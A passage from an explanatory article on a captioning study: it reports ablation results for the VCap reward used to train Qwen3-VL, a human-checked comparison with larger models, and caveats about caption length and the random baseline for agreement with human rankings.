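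The method did improve both sides in practice. Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL using references written by the untrained model. They measured coverage and factuality on one benchmark, and recall (another measure of coverage) and precision on a second:

| Reward | Coverage | Factuality | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.3 | 76.3 | 55.6 | 82.7 |
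| Full VCap reward | 74.0 | 81.5 | 58.8 | 87.8 |
| Without the reference caption | 70.2 | 76.3 | 53.2 | 85.8 |
| Without the image | 73.8 | 81.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| Without the completeness score | 72.9 | 81.0 | 55.3 | 87.9 |
| Without the correctness score | 73.3 | 76.0 | 58.6 | 87.0 |

Without a reference, precision rose but coverage and recall fell below their starting values, even though the rater still scored completeness separately. This supports the idea that raters overlook omissions when they have nothing to compare a caption with. Removing the image did much less harm, so most of the signal seems to have come from comparing two captions.

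In a second round, the researchers used the trained model to write new references and trained again from the original model. They compared the resulting captions with those of four larger models on 500 images. An open Qwen model proposed omissions and errors, an automatic filter removed some, and people checked the rest. Only 59% of about 55,700 proposed omissions and 44% of about 7,100 proposed errors passed both steps. Some of the rejected items were subjective or impossible to decide, but the contrast with Gemini's 87% suggests that the quality of an error list depends heavily on the rater.

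People gave VCap the best average rank. Its captions had 8.3 confirmed omissions and 1.0 confirmed errors each, but they averaged 1,511 words. Seed 2.0 Pro, a commercial model, had 8.6 omissions and 0.9 errors with captions about a third as long. The comparison also favored long captions, because each model's captions served as references for the others. The other four models were checked against VCap's very detailed captions, while VCap was checked only against much shorter ones.

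The reward matched human rankings on 61.1% of pairs, which Lu and colleagues compare with 50% for random choice. But ties count as agreement, as in RLAIF-V's figures, so the random baseline could be higher.
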